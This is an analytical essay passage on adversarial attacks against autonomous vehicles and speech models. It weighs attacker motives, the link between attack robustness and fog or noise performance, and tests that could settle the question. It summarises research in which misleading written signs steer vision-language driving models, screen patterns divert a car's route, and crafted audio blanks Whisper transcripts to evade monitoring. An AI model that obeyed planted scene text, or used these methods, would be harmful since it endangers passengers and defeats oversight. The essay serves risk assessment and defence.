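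Most of the people who have attacked robotaxis apparently wanted to stop, damage or protest against them, and cones and eggs were enough for that. Their attacks are weaker evidence about what a future attacker would do if they wanted a crash to look like the company's fault.

The risk could also change quickly, because a pattern that fools one car might fool a whole fleet, much as several Waymos drove into closed freeway lanes on the same day. Once someone has paid to design a pattern and published it, others only have to pay to print it. Regular retraining may stop the pattern from working, but an operator who doesn't know about the pattern can't check whether it still works.

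Companies may have a duty to consider attacks that have not yet happened. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", though this requirement does not apply directly to cars. Even without such a duty, a car maker would struggle to argue after a crash that nobody could have foreseen stickers on a stop sign, because researchers have published so much about them. A duty to deal with such attacks would not necessarily require a robust model, since a map that already shows the stop sign might protect the car better.

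### Do attacks expose everyday weaknesses?

Even if nobody ever attacks a car, searching for the worst input might reveal weaknesses that ordinary noise or weather would also trigger. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues provided the clearest argument for such a link in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). If the boundary between two labels is roughly flat, the distance from an image to the nearest error is:

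distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the strength of the random noise, μ is the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations, as in randomised smoothing. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and noise with a σ of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical noisy copy is about 39 units from the original. If the model gets 1% of the copies wrong, the nearest error is 0.23 units from the original, nearly 170 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

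A model that occasionally misclassifies images with random noise added will therefore also misclassify some images very close to the original, and an attacker can find them. To double the distance from the original image to the nearest mistake, a developer would have to reduce the error rate in noise from 1% to about 1 in 600,000. Ford and colleagues found that the distances they measured on real image classifiers were close to this prediction. They recommended also testing defences on ordinary corruptions, because a defence that improves accuracy only under attack may be disrupting the attacker's search without removing the mistakes.

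Yin and colleagues, in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), found that adversarial training improved performance under noise and blur but worsened it in fog and at altered contrast. Noise changes fine detail, whereas fog changes brightness across large areas of the image. Adversarial training could therefore make a self-driving car's perception worse in fog, one of the conditions that matter most.

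Adversarial robustness is linked even more weakly to performance under distribution shift. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) compared 204 image classifiers and found that robustness to artificial disturbances, including attacks, often gave little or no improvement on photographs that differed naturally from the training data. Training on larger and more varied data sometimes helped. In speech transcription, too, the Whisper model that performed best under ordinary disturbances did worse under attack than an older recogniser.

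Worst-case tests are therefore a reasonable way to look for weaknesses to noise-like disturbances, but a poor substitute for tests in fog or with unfamiliar objects. These studies also give developers little reason to use adversarial training to handle either.

### Motives and costs by target

The value of a crafted input depends on what the attacker wants and on what else would achieve it:

| Aim | Possible motive | Simpler method | What a crafted input adds |
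|---|---|---|---|
| Crash a car | Malice or extortion | Cover or remove a sign | People may not notice it, and it may affect only machines |
| Halt a robotaxi | Protest or robbery | Use a cone or stand in front | Very little |
| Divert a robotaxi | Kidnapping or theft of cargo | Halt it, or wait at its destination | The passenger may not notice |
| Falsify a medical or legal record | Fraud or harm to a person | Edit the text | The change looks like a software error |
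| Evade audio monitoring | Spreading banned content, or privacy | Use code words or another service | It can work on any recording |

For medical images, Raff and colleagues argue that someone with enough access to alter a scan unnoticed could more easily change the patient's record. The same is probably true of transcripts, since someone who can alter the audio file before transcription can often access the finished text too. A crafted sound would be more useful to someone in the room who has no access to the computer, but attacks that replace one full sentence with another have not worked well through real loudspeakers. A clinic that deletes its recordings would also lose the best evidence of such an attack.

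Voice assistants differ slightly because a hidden command can have an immediate effect, such as unlocking a door. Gilmer and colleagues note that hiding the command makes sense only if someone is there to hear it and the device does not confirm it aloud.

Evading audio monitoring is the most plausible use of a crafted sound, because the attacker controls the file, can test it privately on a public model and benefits from every upload that gets through. The sound that makes Whisper produce an empty transcript would suit this purpose. A monitoring service could easily catch that attack by flagging any file with an empty transcript in which a separate program detects a voice. A sound that replaced the banned words with harmless ones would be harder to catch.

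### Cars that follow written instructions

Some newer driving models process language as well as images, so they can interpret a sign such as "Road closed, use left lane", but they may also follow a sign put up to mislead them. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano and colleagues designed signs whose wording and appearance caused models that read text to make wrong decisions for cars and drones, and they tested printed signs on a small robotic vehicle. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 generally found that such models can treat text in a scene as an instruction, although these experiments used research models rather than commercial robotaxis.

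Written signs weaken the sceptics' argument about how much effort an attack takes. Researchers used computers to find the most effective wording, but a prankster could try a few phrases with a marker pen. This attack on the perception system would take almost as little effort as placing a cone, and it could do more than stop the car.

A self-driving car has to obey genuine signs at roadworks and detours, so developers can't protect it from misleading signs by making it ignore writing. It needs to use a sign's position, design and surroundings to judge whether the sign is official. Human drivers make the same judgement and sometimes get it wrong, so a convincing false detour sign could mislead them too.

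### Diverting a car without a crash

Sun and colleagues studied attacks that divert a self-driving car from its route, which a bag over a stop sign cannot do. The patterns on the attacker's screen worked equally often on two driving models, one of which processes language as well as images. Across both models, the attack succeeded on 25 of 26 routes with one junction, but only 20 of 26 with three. If each extra junction kept reducing success by the same proportion, the rate would be about 35% with ten junctions.

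Some of the failures came from simulator crashes, so these figures may understate the attack's reliability. But heavy rain and reflections on the screen also made the attack fail. A filter that smooths suspicious parts of the image reduced successful diversions from 13 of 14 routes to 9 of 14, but four of the cars that escaped had already covered 98% or 99% of the attacker's route.

Software updates might not stop the attack either. Sun and colleagues designed patterns on one version of a model and tested them on two other versions. On four routes, the cars followed 79% to 100% of the attacker's route.

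The physical evidence is much weaker. In an indoor test, a phone on the back of one model car displayed patterns to a second model car, which was instructed to go straight. The patterns turned the second car's steering by an average of 20.5° to the left and 13.1° to the right. This shows that the attack can influence steering through a real camera, but not that it can lead a full-size car through a city.

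An attacker who wants to reach a passenger can also just stop the car, as the incidents in San Francisco and Denver show. This takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of the car's software. Diverting the car would be worth the extra effort mainly if the attacker needed to move the passenger or cargo somewhere quieter without raising an alarm.

### Evidence that would change minds

A confirmed crash caused by a crafted pattern would do most to change the sceptics' view. They should also reconsider if researchers made a pattern that worked at normal speeds on several current commercial cars, without access to the cars' software. A free program that produced such patterns would matter even if nobody had used it, because it would remove most of the design work. Written signs could provide the first real cases, since they require the least skill.

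If operators searched for attacks and found none, people who consider attacks a serious risk should worry less. An operator could list every sign on its map that its cars failed to detect, then inspect the stored images for alterations. Publishing the results would give the first count of attempts, including those made with bags, graffiti and stickers. This search would miss fake signs, so the operator would also have to check detections of signs that are not on the map.

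Apruzzese and colleagues recommend bug bounties, which are prizes for successful attacks. These prizes could help estimate how much an attack costs. An unclaimed prize of $1,000 would be weak evidence that attacks are difficult. The evidence would be much stronger if a robotaxi company offered $1 million for a printed pattern that made its complete vehicle run a stop sign on a test track, and many skilled teams failed.

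Finding out whether worst-case tests are useful for everyday safety requires a different experiment. A developer could rank several detectors by how well they perform under attack, then run them all on the same fleet recordings and count each detector's dangerous misses in fog, glare and unfamiliar scenes. If the ranking predicted those misses better than ordinary accuracy did, worst-case tests would be worth running even if nobody attacked a car.
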